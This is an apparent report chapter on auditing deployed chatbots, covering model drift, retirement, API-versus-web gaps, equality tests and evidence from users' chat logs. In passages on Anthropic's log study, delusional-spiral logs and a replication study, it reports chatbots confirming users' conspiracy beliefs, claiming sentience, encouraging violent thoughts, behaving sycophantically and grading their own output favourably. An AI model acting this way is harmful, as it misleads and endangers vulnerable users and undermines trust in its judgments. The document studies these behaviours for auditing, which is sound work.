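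The researchers attribute the variety to personalisation, but the comparison can't isolate its effect because users' accounts also differed from the API in their system prompts and other layers between the user and the model. A stronger test would compare the same accounts with memory on and off.

Suppose an auditor of the bank's chatbot sets up two groups of accounts, one with earlier conversations in standard English and the other with the same conversations in imperfect English. The auditor then uses every account to ask an identically worded question about a high-interest loan. With memory off, the chatbot recommends the loan to 10% of each group. With memory on, it recommends the loan to 12% of the first group and 20% of the second. The 8-point gap must come from the histories, because the question is identical. Each group needs several accounts, since accounts may differ for other reasons.

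Wang, Ho and Koyejo also tried to imitate real users through the API. They placed randomly chosen past conversations, relevant past conversations, or a description of the user before the question. The descriptions tended to produce the most varied recommendations, sometimes more varied than those real users received. The researchers see this as a promising substitute for real accounts. But an audit for discrimination needs to reproduce which users get which answers, not just how much the answers vary. Simulated profiles could produce the right spread of loan advice while giving the worst advice to the wrong customers.

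Even a crude imitation of product use can reveal behaviour that ordinary API tests miss. In one study, researchers put 514 academic questions to GPT-4o mini with ten different conversation histories. For 23% of the questions, at least one history led to an answer that had not appeared in ten ordinary API runs.

### Audits of live search and political claims

Some products have to be audited where people use them. Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, are one example because they depend on the search system as well as on a language model. In *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) examined 1,508 searches about pregnancy and baby care. They drew on a public log of real Bing searches and controlled for location, browser and settings. People rather than language models graded almost everything, because earlier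 research had found only moderate agreement between human and model grades.

An AI Overview appeared for 84% of the searches. In 22%, it appeared together with a featured snippet, an extract that Google takes from a single web page. The two were inconsistent in a third of these cases, or about 110 searches. Comparing them lets an auditor find a problem without first establishing the correct medical answer, but it doesn't show which of the two is wrong.

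Hu and colleagues also found that only 11% of AI Overviews and 7% of snippets included a medical safeguard. These figures are harder to interpret, since some questions about babies hardly need a safeguard. More reassuringly, when the researchers held the topic and type of question constant, they found no evidence that AI Overviews echoed the positive or negative slant of a search.

Scarso and colleagues audited how chatbots judge political speech presented as science. They asked the chatbots to rate the scientific credibility of a statement from 0 to 100. The statement began with accepted ideas about evolution and moved to the unsupported claim that migration erodes an ethnic group's genetic interests. To check that the chatbots could use the scale, the researchers included two control statements, one well established and one discredited. All the chatbots rated the established statement at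 95 or above on average and the discredited one at 5 or below.

The researchers repeated the test over four periods, usually with 20 to 30 runs through each API. They ran the web tests by hand from two accounts per model. The table shows some average ratings of the political statement from February 2026.

| Model | API | Web |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 75.0 | 5.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.0 | 35.7 |
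| GPT-5.2 | 20.0 | 20.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.0 | 17.0 |

Grok's average score on the web doesn't match any of its answers. It gave a 0 without explanation in 13 of 15 runs, and 40 and 42 in the other two. The researchers interpreted the zeros as a malfunction, partly because the versions of Grok that reasoned before answering gave moderate scores with explanations. Averages can also hide refusals. In November 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 declined to rate the statement in all 15 web runs but rated it 25 in every run through the API.

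The API runs used temperature zero and the web runs used the provider's setting, so some of the extra variation on the web is unsurprising. The audit is good evidence that a chatbot's verdict on a claim can differ between the API and the web interface, but it tested only one political claim, so it can't show how the chatbots handle political misinformation in general.

### Terms of service and blocked automation

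Wang, Baumann and colleagues used browser automation in their audit, but they warn that a platform's terms of service may restrict it, even for research. They sent at most 150 prompts every three hours and paused for two hours whenever a provider told them they had reached a limit. At that pace, one account would need about 29 hours to run their 1,458 prompts once. They released their software with advice to follow the applicable terms and laws, but other researchers may face legal or practical barriers to repeating the work.

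Platforms also block automation. Lipphardt and colleagues tried to automate their queries, failed, and entered them by hand, which helps to explain why they collected only one response to each. Entering queries by hand avoids this obstacle but keeps samples small, as in the audit of Amazon's shopping chatbot. Klem and Peters did automate their 57,000-response study, using software that could resume after an interruption, but they note that bot detection and redesigned web pages can still break such tools.

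Auditors can instead ask people to use their own accounts, the approach Sandvig and colleagues preferred for internet platforms in 2014. Wang, Ho and Koyejo did this, which gave them real histories that new accounts lack. However, they used only 13 prompts because their pilot participants tended to drop out of longer surveys.

Kirgis and colleagues have asked providers for an API that reproduces the chat interface as closely as possible, including the router that sends sensitive conversations to a different model. Wang, Ho and Koyejo have asked for anonymised or synthetic user profiles. Both would help, but auditors would have to trust the provider that the substitute resembles the product, so they would still need to run some tests through the real interface.

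### Combining the two routes

Through the API, an auditor can send thousands of prompts overnight, control the temperature and add or remove a system prompt. Some providers offer dated versions of their models, so another researcher can repeat the test on the same version, while a chat interface usually offers only the current one. The API's low cost also makes frequent measurement practical. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) uses OpenAI's APIs to track moderation over time and treats part of the results as a guide to what people experience on the ChatGPT website. Differences between the API and the website make that assumption risky unless someone regularly checks it against the website.

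The method for correcting an automated grader with human labels can also correct API results to estimate the rate of harmful answers in the chat interface. Auditors submit a random sample of the prompts through the interface and use those answers in place of the human labels. Suppose 12% of 10,000 API answers are harmful, and in a sample of 500 prompts the rate is 12% through the API and 16% through the interface. Adding the 4-point difference to the rate for all 10,000 API answers gives a corrected estimate of 16% for the interface.

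Whether the API results improve this estimate depends on how often the two routes disagree about the same prompt.

| Prompts in the sample with different results | Standard error of the corrected estimate |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.0 points |
| 10% | 1.4 points |
| 15% | 1.8 points |

The 500 interface answers alone give a standard error of 1.6 points. If the interface and the API give different answers on 15% of prompts, the auditor would therefore do better to ignore the 10,000 API answers. The auditor can estimate the disagreement rate from a small pilot before paying for the full API test.

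This method requires access to the right model. An outside auditor may not know which model the bank's chatbot uses, and would have to do all the testing through the chat window. An auditor working for the bank could ask for a test copy of the whole application, with the same system prompt, policy search and filters, and send prompts to it automatically. That would provide most of the API's scale and control without breaking terms of service, but the auditor would also need to send some of the prompts through the live chatbot to confirm that the copy behaved the same way.

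## Repeating the audit as models change

The bank's test copy matches the live chatbot only until somebody changes one of them. The provider may retire the model, give its name to a newer one, or change the filters and servers that deliver it, and the bank may rewrite its system prompt. An auditor who measured a gap in refund rates in March therefore needs a reason to believe the gap still exists in December.

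### How a result goes out of date

In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) distinguishes version drift from product drift. In version drift, the model stays the same but the provider changes how it runs. Anthropic did this on 1 July 2026, when it redeployed Claude Fable 5 with a new safety filter and unchanged weights. In product drift, the name comes to refer to a different model or stops working. Since 8 October 2026, Google has passed requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. It disclosed the switch in a changelog, but the answers alone would not have alerted an auditor.

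*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023) is the best-known early evidence that models can change without notice. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou put the same questions to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in March and June 2023. GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51%, about the same as guessing, and it became more reluctant to answer sensitive questions. OpenAI had not disclosed when or how it updated the models. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) replied that the results showed no loss of ability, because slightly different prompts could still produce the right answers. This distinction matters less to an auditor of social harms, since customers experience the model's behaviour, whatever its underlying ability. By contrast, *A Manager and an AI Walk into a Bar* (2025) found that an early and a late version of GPT-3.5 responded largely consistently in tests of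 18 biases in managerial decisions.

Small changes to the prompt can also affect an audit's results. The standard prompt format for Meta's Llama models includes the current date, below a line stating that the model's knowledge ends in December 2023. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) reports that giving Llama 3.2 3B a date in 1941 lowered its score on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, by 18.8 percentage points. The drop disappeared when the researchers changed the stated end of the model's knowledge to 1900. They had searched for dates with large effects, so the results of an ordinary audit repeated a year later may change much less. But an auditor who doesn't record the date line can't rule it out as the cause of a change in results.

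An audit cannot be repeated once the model it tested has been retired. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) found that ten of the 15 models named in its own study were no longer available by August 2026. Biomedical researchers face the same problem, and *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) tracks how many of their papers appeared within two years of a model's retirement date or after it had been retired.

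Developers switch models much faster than academics publish results about them. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,845 publications that compared language models and found that the median model was 474 days old when the results appeared online. The yearly median rose from 246 days in 2023 to 531 in 2026. Cawley (2026), in *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release them*, reports that models used through Vercel, a company that hosts web applications, have a half-life of six weeks.

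A finding isn't wrong just because the model tested is old. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) points out that a 500-day-old study may still be authoritative about what it measured, while a 20-day-old benchmark may mislead if it is presented as evidence about "AI" in general. Auditors have to repeat a test to find out whether its results still hold as models change.

### An investment audit in three rounds

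Facchini repeated one audit three times over 13 months. Each prompt asked a model to act as an experienced venture capitalist and decide whether to invest in a start-up and, if so, how many euros. The start-up had built an AI tool for learning languages. Only the founder's name, pronouns and university varied.

The 36 names signalled the founder's gender and one of six origins: White American, French, Han Chinese, Latinx, Kurdish or Roma. Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua counted as elite universities, and Utah, Sussex and the Harbin Institute of Technology as non-elite. Combining every name with every university gave 216 founders. With 25 repeats of each, one run of a model on one pitch took 5,400 requests.

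| Date | Models | Pitches | Requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 September 2025 | GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1, Mistral Large 2411 | 1 | 21,600 |
| 14 September 2026 | GPT-4.1, a successor from each of the four providers, Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 | 32,400 |
| 18–19 October 2026 | The same six, with Gemini 3.8 Flash in place of 3.7 | 6 | 194,400 |

On the language-learning pitch, founders from elite universities received more money in all 16 runs, with Cohen's *d* between 0.17 and 0.88. Women also received more than men in every run, with *d* between 0.07 and 0.54. Facchini tracked education because the effect was large, but doesn't call it unfair, since investors might have a good reason to favour graduates of elite universities.

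### The same name a year later

In September 2026, Facchini could still query only one of the original four models, GPT-4.1, under the same name. The table shows its preferences in each round, again measured as *d*. Negative numbers mean the founders listed first received less.

| Comparison | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite and non-elite universities | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
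| Women and men | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| French and White American names | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Roma and White American names | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Kurdish and White American names | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Han Chinese and White American names | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.07 |
| Latinx and White American names | 0.09 | −0.01 | −0.10 |
| Chinese and US universities | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| UK and US universities | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

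Taken together, the nine effects changed significantly over the year (*p* = 0.005). None of the individual changes was significant once Facchini corrected for nine comparisons and treated the 36 names, rather than the 5,400 requests, as the sample. Treating names as the sample is right for a claim about French founders in general, because only six names represented them. The audit therefore gives fairly good evidence that GPT-4.1's pattern of bias changed, but weak evidence about which effects changed.

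The prompts were identical, so their wording cannot explain the change. Chance is harder to rule out. The preference for elite universities fell by 0.10 over a year and moved by only 0.01 over the following five weeks, which suggests a real change. But one repeat gives little information about how much a model normally varies, and some newer models were much less steady. Claude Fable 5.1's preference for elite universities rose from 0.71 to 0.88 in the same five weeks, although its name and settings stayed the same. GPT-5.6 Sol's preference fell from 0.34 to 0.17, but it had already differed between the two halves of the September run, at 0.27 and 0.42.

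Facchini also looked at where GPT-4.1's preference had weakened. The gap between Harvard and Utah shrank from €29,269 to €17,629, while the gap between Oxford and Sussex barely moved, from €16,986 to €16,524. This analysis was exploratory, but it illustrates a danger of repeating an audit with fewer prompts, since an auditor who kept only the British universities would have found almost no change.

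### What the successors inherited

When a provider retires a model, its customers usually move to a successor that nobody has audited for their purpose. Facchini compared the original models with their successors on the language-learning pitch.

| Provider | Elite effect (*d*), original | Elite effect (*d*), successor | Gap in euros, original | Gap in euros, successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.37 | 0.34 | 12,966 | 24,987 |
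| Google | 0.42 | 0.41 | 32,141 | 21,051 |
| DeepSeek | 0.24 | 0.77 | 31,421 | 75,055 |
| Mistral | 0.23 | 0.51 | 24,084 | 19,691 |

All the successor models favoured elite universities, but the size of the effect depends on the measure. Mistral's *d* more than doubled while its gap in euros fell, because the amounts it offered varied much less. OpenAI's *d* hardly changed while its gap in euros nearly doubled. An auditor who chose the measure after seeing the results could report either improvement or deterioration, so every round has to use the same measure.

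DeepSeek's bias also changed form. The original model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others, and gave those it funded €30,435 more on average. Its successor funded elite founders 33 points more often than others, but gave those it funded only €9,403 more. An auditor who measured only how much money funded founders received would have reported a large improvement, although elite founders' overall advantage had more than doubled.

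For all four providers, the nine effects taken together differed significantly between the original model and its successor. Only OpenAI's two models were tested on the same day. The other comparisons span a year, during which the provider may also have changed how it served its models. A researcher looking for the cause would need to resolve that uncertainty, but a company that still relies on the old audit is affected whatever the cause.

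### How much warning providers give

Facchini also coded 43 passages from the public documents of the five providers and Together AI, the platform that hosted DeepSeek's models.

| Company | Stated notice before retiring a model | Notice for a model in the audit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months for GPT-4.1 |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months for Mistral Large 2411 |
| Google | None for stable models | About 3.5 months for Gemini 2.0 Flash |
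| Anthropic | 60 days | No retirement yet |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks | A removal date only, for DeepSeek-V3.1 |

OpenAI and Mistral each gave half the notice stated in their own policies. OpenAI's policy allows a shorter period for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason in this case. None of the contracts guaranteed that a particular model would stay stable. Anthropic's 60-day notice period, for example, is in its documentation, which it can edit, rather than in its commercial terms. Large customers may negotiate better terms in private contracts, which Facchini did not examine.

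These periods concern retirement, and providers give even less information about version drift. OpenAI says that it changes its infrastructure a few times a year and that this can alter a model's output, but it doesn't say when the changes happen. One of them could explain the change in GPT-4.1, though no document confirms this.

### Does bias belong to a class of models?

Facchini concludes that bias persists across a class of models, but that the evidence for it is valid only as long as the tested model is in use. If so, auditors could test for the same property in a provider's successive models and reach a conclusion that still holds after each model is replaced.

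The October round offers some support. Facchini ran six models on six pitches, including software for delivery firms and a marketplace for second-hand children's clothes. The preference for elite universities was statistically significant in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and pitch, and all three exceptions came from GPT-5.6 Sol. The size of the preference varied between pitches, by a factor of 2.7 for Mistral's model.

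But all six pitches came from one kind of decision and used the same instructions, names and universities. ChatGPT generated the names, and nobody checked whether people associate them with the intended groups. Facchini also developed the theory after collecting the first two rounds of data, so those rounds are not an independent test of it.

The choice of education is a bigger limitation. A model trained on a lot of text about start-ups will have learned that investors like Harvard graduates, and its developer has little reason to train that preference away. Developers do try to remove racial and gender bias, which could make those biases less stable. In the audit, the effects of French and Chinese names in GPT-4.1 moved towards or past zero while the education effect kept most of its size, which fits this explanation. However, the preference for women appeared in every run, which is evidence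 against it.

Results from other settings are less favourable to the theory. Abeliuk and colleagues' test with Chilean names found a significant bias in tone in Qwen-2.5 but not in Qwen-3.6, so a bias can fade within one family of models. Facchini's evidence supports the narrower claim that language models in general favour elite education when they act as investors. The bank's auditor could not infer from it that a refund gap would persist after a change of model.

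### Fifty findings on newer models

A much broader study suggests that many findings do not last. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They fitted a trend to each finding's results by release date and estimated how much of the original effect remained on 30 September 2026. They classed a finding as expired if a fifth or less of the effect remained.

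By this standard, 22 findings (44%) had expired, 17 (34%) had weakened, eight (16%) had persisted and three (6%) had strengthened. In 2023, for instance, researchers found that 55% of the citations in ChatGPT's literature reviews were fake, but recent models rarely invent any. The expired effects lasted about 16 months on average, according to Gubailovsky (2026) in the Russian magazine *TechInsider*.

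Social bias has lasted longer than errors of that kind. Queen and Zou classify several social biases as weakened, meaning that newer models still show them, but to a lesser degree. Gubailovsky reports that the stereotype of Black women as "resilient" lasted more than three years. However, models no longer fail to answer more often in Arabic than in English.

Six of the 11 claims about sycophancy and deception had expired, including the claim that models abandon correct answers when a user challenges them. But models' tendency to praise whatever the user prefers had become stronger. An auditor who tested only whether a chatbot held to its answers could therefore conclude that sycophancy was disappearing, despite the high rates that Klem and Peters measured in 2026. Language models acting as graders also favoured their own output more than before, which is a reason to recheck an automated grader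 whenever its model changes.

These percentages do not predict the results of any particular audit. Widely cited findings tend to be striking, and striking results often shrink when a study is repeated, even if the system has not changed. If the original model is no longer available, researchers cannot fully separate that shrinkage from real improvement. The trend also combines many models, so an effect can count as expired while some models still show it strongly.

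Queen and Zou's results conflict with Facchini's less than they first appear to. Most of the findings that expired were failures of ability, which developers have good reason to fix, while those that persisted or strengthened were mostly about preferences and judgement. The two studies also used different standards. Facchini tested whether the preference for elite universities still had the same direction, while Queen and Zou measured how much of an effect was left. By Queen and Zou's standard, GPT-4.1's preference for French names would have expired within a year.

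### A fixed panel and a version record

An auditor can notice such changes as they happen by sending the same set of prompts at regular intervals. Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, propose doing this daily or weekly on a wide range of political topics and keeping all the answers. Their main reason is that answers nobody saved can't be recovered later. If a chatbot misinformed voters about their eligibility last month, a researcher who starts today cannot find out what it told them.

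Frequent checks have to be small to be affordable, which limits what they can detect. When an effect is modest and the two groups are equal in size, the standard error of *d* is about 2/√*N*, where *N* is the number of answers. Facchini's 5,400 answers give a standard error of about 0.03. A weekly check that asked about each of the 216 founders once would have a standard error of about 0.14. That is too large to detect a fall in *d* of 0.10, like GPT-4.1's, but small enough to detect a jump from 0.24 to 0.77, like the one between DeepSeek's models. Both standard errors treat the answers as independent, so the true uncertainty is somewhat larger.

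Repeated tests also produce false alarms. If the bank's auditor tests for a change every week at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95<sup>52</sup>, or 93%. A threshold of 0.1% would reduce this to 5%, but real changes would take longer to detect. Alternatively, the auditor can keep the 5% threshold and collect a new sample after each alarm, acting only if the change appears again. The chance of acting on a false alarm in a year would then be about 12%.

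The auditor also needs a version record for each answer. Facchini recommends recording the model name requested, the model name returned, and any fingerprint, a code that some providers return to identify the configuration behind an answer. The record should also include the full prompt and the scoring rules, so that the auditor doesn't mistake a change in the test for a change in the model. The bank could add the versions of its system prompt, policy documents and filters.

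Facchini's saved copies of the prompts ruled out a change in wording, but the 2025 round did not store the name of the model that answered, so nobody can now confirm which model it was. A version record is not enough by itself, because Claude Fable 5.1's preference for elite universities grew between September and October 2026 while the returned model name stayed the same.

### Testing whether the model is still the same

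Statistical tests can check a model's identity without relying on its name. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collected answers from an API and from a reference copy of the model, then tested whether the two sets could have come from the same source. Their method uses the maximum mean discrepancy, whose square is

average *k*(*x*, *x*′) + average *k*(*y*, *y*′) − 2 × average *k*(*x*, *y*),

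where *x* and *x*′ are answers from the API, *y* and *y*′ are answers from the reference copy, and *k* measures how similar two texts are. Suppose two API answers have an average similarity of 0.6, two reference answers also have 0.6, but an API answer and a reference answer have only 0.5. The result is 0.6 + 0.6 − 1.0, or 0.2. If both sets came from the same model, it would be close to zero. To judge whether 0.2 could be due to chance, an auditor can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and see how often the result is as large.

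The method had a median detection rate of 77.4% across alterations such as compressing the model to save money, using an average of ten answers per prompt. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed from those produced by the weights Meta had released.

A provider that recognises an unusual test query could send it to the genuine model and serve everyone else a cheaper one. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) addresses this with a test that uses ordinary prompts and needs only one API answer to each. The auditor generates several answers to each prompt on a local copy of the genuine model, scores them along with the API's answer, and finds where the API's answer ranks. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely, so a cluster of high or low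 ranks suggests a substitution.

These tests need a reference copy of the model, so they don't work on closed models such as GPT or Claude. For those, the auditor can compare the API's current answers with its earlier ones. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) treats this as a test of whether the model's parameters are the same at two times. Because the auditor takes the later measurement repeatedly, it focuses on keeping the number of queries low.

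A test can come back positive even if the provider hasn't swapped the model. *API-TAIL* (2026) notes that, in controlled experiments, different serving software can change the output even when the weights and settings are fixed. A change in the output also may not affect how anyone is treated. For example, a provider might alter the style of a chatbot's answers without changing its decisions about refunds. Because these tests cost much less than an audit, they are most useful for deciding when to repeat one.

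### When to audit again

Some rules let a company rely on an audit for a fixed period, such as a year in New York City. Facchini would instead tie new audits to events, including a retirement notice, an announced redirect or a changed fingerprint. For the bank's chatbot, changes to the middle layers should also prompt a new audit.

Auditors cannot rely on events alone to decide when to repeat an audit, because providers rarely say when they made the changes that cause version drift. In Kirgis and colleagues' audit of delusional conversations, ChatGPT-5's results reversed within two months, which shows how much behaviour can change while a model's name stays the same. A sensible schedule would combine a small weekly panel with a full audit after any announced change or confirmed alarm. The auditor could also repeat the full audit at set intervals to catch gradual changes too small for the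 panel to detect.

After a provider announces a model's retirement, the auditor can run the full audit on the old model and its replacement on the same day, before the old model is retired. This separates the effect of the new model from the effect of time. Facchini could do this only for OpenAI. With three months' notice, the bank would have time to run the comparison and fix any problems it found. Two weeks might be enough to run the comparison but not to fix the problems.

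### Keeping the panel out of the training data

A fixed panel makes results comparable, but it can stop measuring what it was meant to measure. If its prompts are public, they may end up in a later model's training data, and the model may learn the expected answers without treating people any better. This could explain some of the improvement found in Queen and Zou's study, which reused published tests.

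One remedy is to test with material that did not exist when the developer trained the model. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, describes how LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, records when its contest problems were published so that testers can choose ones newer than a model's training data. The bank's auditor could similarly write questions about new fees or recent changes in the law. This works less well for matched-prompt tests, because a familiar CV with a new name still resembles earlier tests.

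The auditor can also keep part of the panel unpublished and compare results on the two parts. Suppose after an update, the rate of harmful answers falls from 20% to 8% on the published questions but only from 20% to 18% on the unpublished ones. The chatbot has probably improved by about 2 percentage points, and the other 10 points of the drop on the published questions may come from training on them.

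The provider receives unpublished questions as soon as the auditor sends them, so the auditor has to replace some of them regularly. New questions may be harder or easier than the old ones, so the auditor should run both sets on the same day before switching. If the new questions produce harmful answers 3 percentage points more often, the auditor can subtract 3 points from later results to keep them roughly comparable with earlier ones. The size of this difference may change as models change, which is a reason to replace only a few questions at a time.

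## Evidence from users and affected communities

A panel of questions covers only what the auditor thought to ask, however often the auditor refreshes it. It could miss, for example, the danger to a customer who confides in the bank's chatbot about an abusive partner who can read the messages on their joint account. The panel also doesn't measure how many customers a known problem affects. If the chatbot gives harmful advice in 20% of its answers about high-interest loans, the auditor still doesn't know whether ten or ten thousand customers a day ask about such loans, or how many of them then borrow.

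*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) divides evaluation into three levels. At the capability level, an evaluator tests the system alone, for example by counting how often it states falsehoods. At the human interaction level, the evaluator studies whether people believe those falsehoods, which depends on who they are and how the product presents its answers. At the systemic impact level, the evaluator looks for wider effects on society, the economy or the environment, such as a loss of trust in the news. Matched-prompt tests and fixed panels belong to the first level. When Weidinger and colleagues surveyed existing evaluations in October 2023, they found few at the other two levels.

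### Counting harms in a provider's logs

A provider can measure how often a harm occurs because it has its users' conversations. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at the time for Anthropic, which makes Claude. The researchers looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement or take over personal decisions. A small model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a larger one rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". Software then grouped similar conversations and summarised each group, so the researchers could study patterns without reading private chats.

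About one conversation in 1,300 (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. In some of these, Claude confirmed that relatives or intelligence services were conspiring against the user. At the same rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three harms, compared with under 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of the total. An auditor could use such figures to decide which subjects to test most heavily.

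The researchers mostly measured the potential for harm. In 0.048% of conversations, they found signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief. They regard this as a lower bound because people who regret following Claude's advice may never come back to say so. They also examined each conversation separately, so they could not track harm that built up over months.

False alarms could instead make the figures too high. If the model wrongly rated one in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, those errors would account for about two-thirds of the 0.076%. The researchers report that over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but this is a lenient test. A model that rated every conversation "mild" would pass it on all but the severe ones.

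Outsiders cannot check the result without access to Anthropic's data, and releasing more detail could harm users. *CanaryBench* (2026), a test of whether summaries of grouped conversations leak private information, gives the example of a summary that includes an email address alongside the topic of anxiety medication. Anyone who knows the address could connect its owner with a mental health problem. Checking a detector for false alarms can also compromise privacy, because, as *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) notes, reviewers usually do it by reading the users' conversations that the detector flagged. The paper suggests using synthetic or outside conversations instead, but warns that a detector's probabilities may not carry over from these to live traffic.

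### Asking users for their conversations

Outside auditors can ask users to donate their chat histories. Diakopoulos considers donated data more realistic than data from simulated users. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), researchers recruited 300 people who obtained their histories from OpenAI under the right of access in European data protection law. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) draws on 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in India, Pakistan, Brazil and Nigeria, populations that earlier privacy research had largely neglected.

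The main weakness is that donors differ from other users. *Bowling with ChatGPT* required at least 100 conversations, which excluded occasional users. Many people also decline or drop out. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) recruited from an earlier study in which 767 of 2,884 participants (27%) had finished and donated their histories. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) compared 237 chat donors with non-donors among users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with artificial characters. Single people, long-standing users and those who disclosed more to the chatbot were more likely to donate. People with higher well-being and the most intensive users were less likely to.

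Such differences can badly distort an estimate. Suppose 2% of the bank's customers have received harmful advice, and they are three times as likely as other customers to donate their chats. They will make up 5.8% of the donors. *The Rise of AI Companions* uses a statistical model of who donates to adjust its results, but this adjustment can fail if an unmeasured factor also affects the decision to donate.

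Donated chats can also lack context. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), an audit of companion chatbots, started with 553 donated transcripts and kept 145 after removing very short ones and role-play unrelated to the user's real identity. The transcripts did not record how users had set up their chatbots' personalities. If a Character.AI chatbot responded badly to someone in distress, the auditors could not tell how much of the response was due to the company and how much to the character the user had designed.

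Some researchers seek out people who have been harmed. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) draws on 391,562 messages collected from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The researchers developed 28 labels for what users and chatbots did, and had a language model apply them. On a sample of 560 messages, the model's agreement with the researchers was 0.57 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers' agreement with one another was 0.61.

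The chatbots described themselves as sentient in 21% of their messages. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged them in a third of cases. Conversations tended to continue for much longer after expressions of romantic interest. An auditor could test for each of these patterns, but would have had trouble thinking of some of them.

The study cannot show how common such spirals are, because the researchers chose people who had been through one. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, but the study had no comparison group of users who came to no harm, so it is unclear whether sycophancy was more common in these conversations than in others.

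### Testing whether people are better or worse off

Experiments can supplement chatbot logs by measuring what people do with the answers. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems and asked them to name conditions that might be responsible and choose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use either one of three language models or whatever they would normally use, which for most people was an internet search or their own knowledge.

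| How often a relevant condition appeared | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answer when given the full description | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Anywhere in the conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important details, and the participant added more symptoms later in only seven of those. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and participants were little better than chance at picking out the correct ones. The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high for participants without an assigned model as for those with one.

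Tests without human participants did not predict these failures. The models' scores on medical exam questions about the same conditions were largely unrelated to how well people did when using the models. When the researchers replaced the participants with simulated users, the simulated users did better than real people, and their results correlated only weakly with those of real people.

The three models are old, and newer ones may ask better follow-up questions, so the percentages should not be applied to today's chatbots. The participants were also imagining their symptoms, and someone in real pain might describe them more fully, or panic. But an auditor could not reasonably have given real patients untested advice, and the experiment is strong evidence that a model's knowledge is a poor predictor of how much it helps its users.

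Experiments can also test whether human review corrects a biased model. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people choose job candidates with help from a simulated AI whose racial bias the researchers controlled. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that the candidates were equally qualified men, and that participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they had no AI or a neutral one. According to HR Dive, a trade publication, participants' choices matched the recommendations of a moderately biased AI and were only slightly less biased than those of a severely biased one.

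Because the researchers set the bias themselves, this experiment doesn't show how biased real hiring tools are. A matched-prompt test can measure a real tool's bias, and an experiment like this one can then estimate how much of that bias reaches the final decision. The result casts doubt on the claim that a biased tool is harmless because a person makes the final choice.

### Learning from complaints

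Auditors can search public discussions for harms they have not thought of. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026. The model identified 575,000 posts about harm from AI and sorted the problems into 12 categories and 47 subcategories without starting from an existing list.

They then compared the result with the 24 categories in the AI risk repository, which merges experts' lists. The Reddit categories fully covered 13 of these, partly covered eight and missed three, including the concentration of power. They also included harms absent from the experts' list, such as unfair treatment of gig workers by pay algorithms and grief at losing an AI companion. Posts about grief rose sharply in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and again in February 2026, when it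 retired GPT-4o for good. For some users, the model's retirement was itself the harm, which an auditor might miss by treating retirement only as an obstacle to repeating a test.

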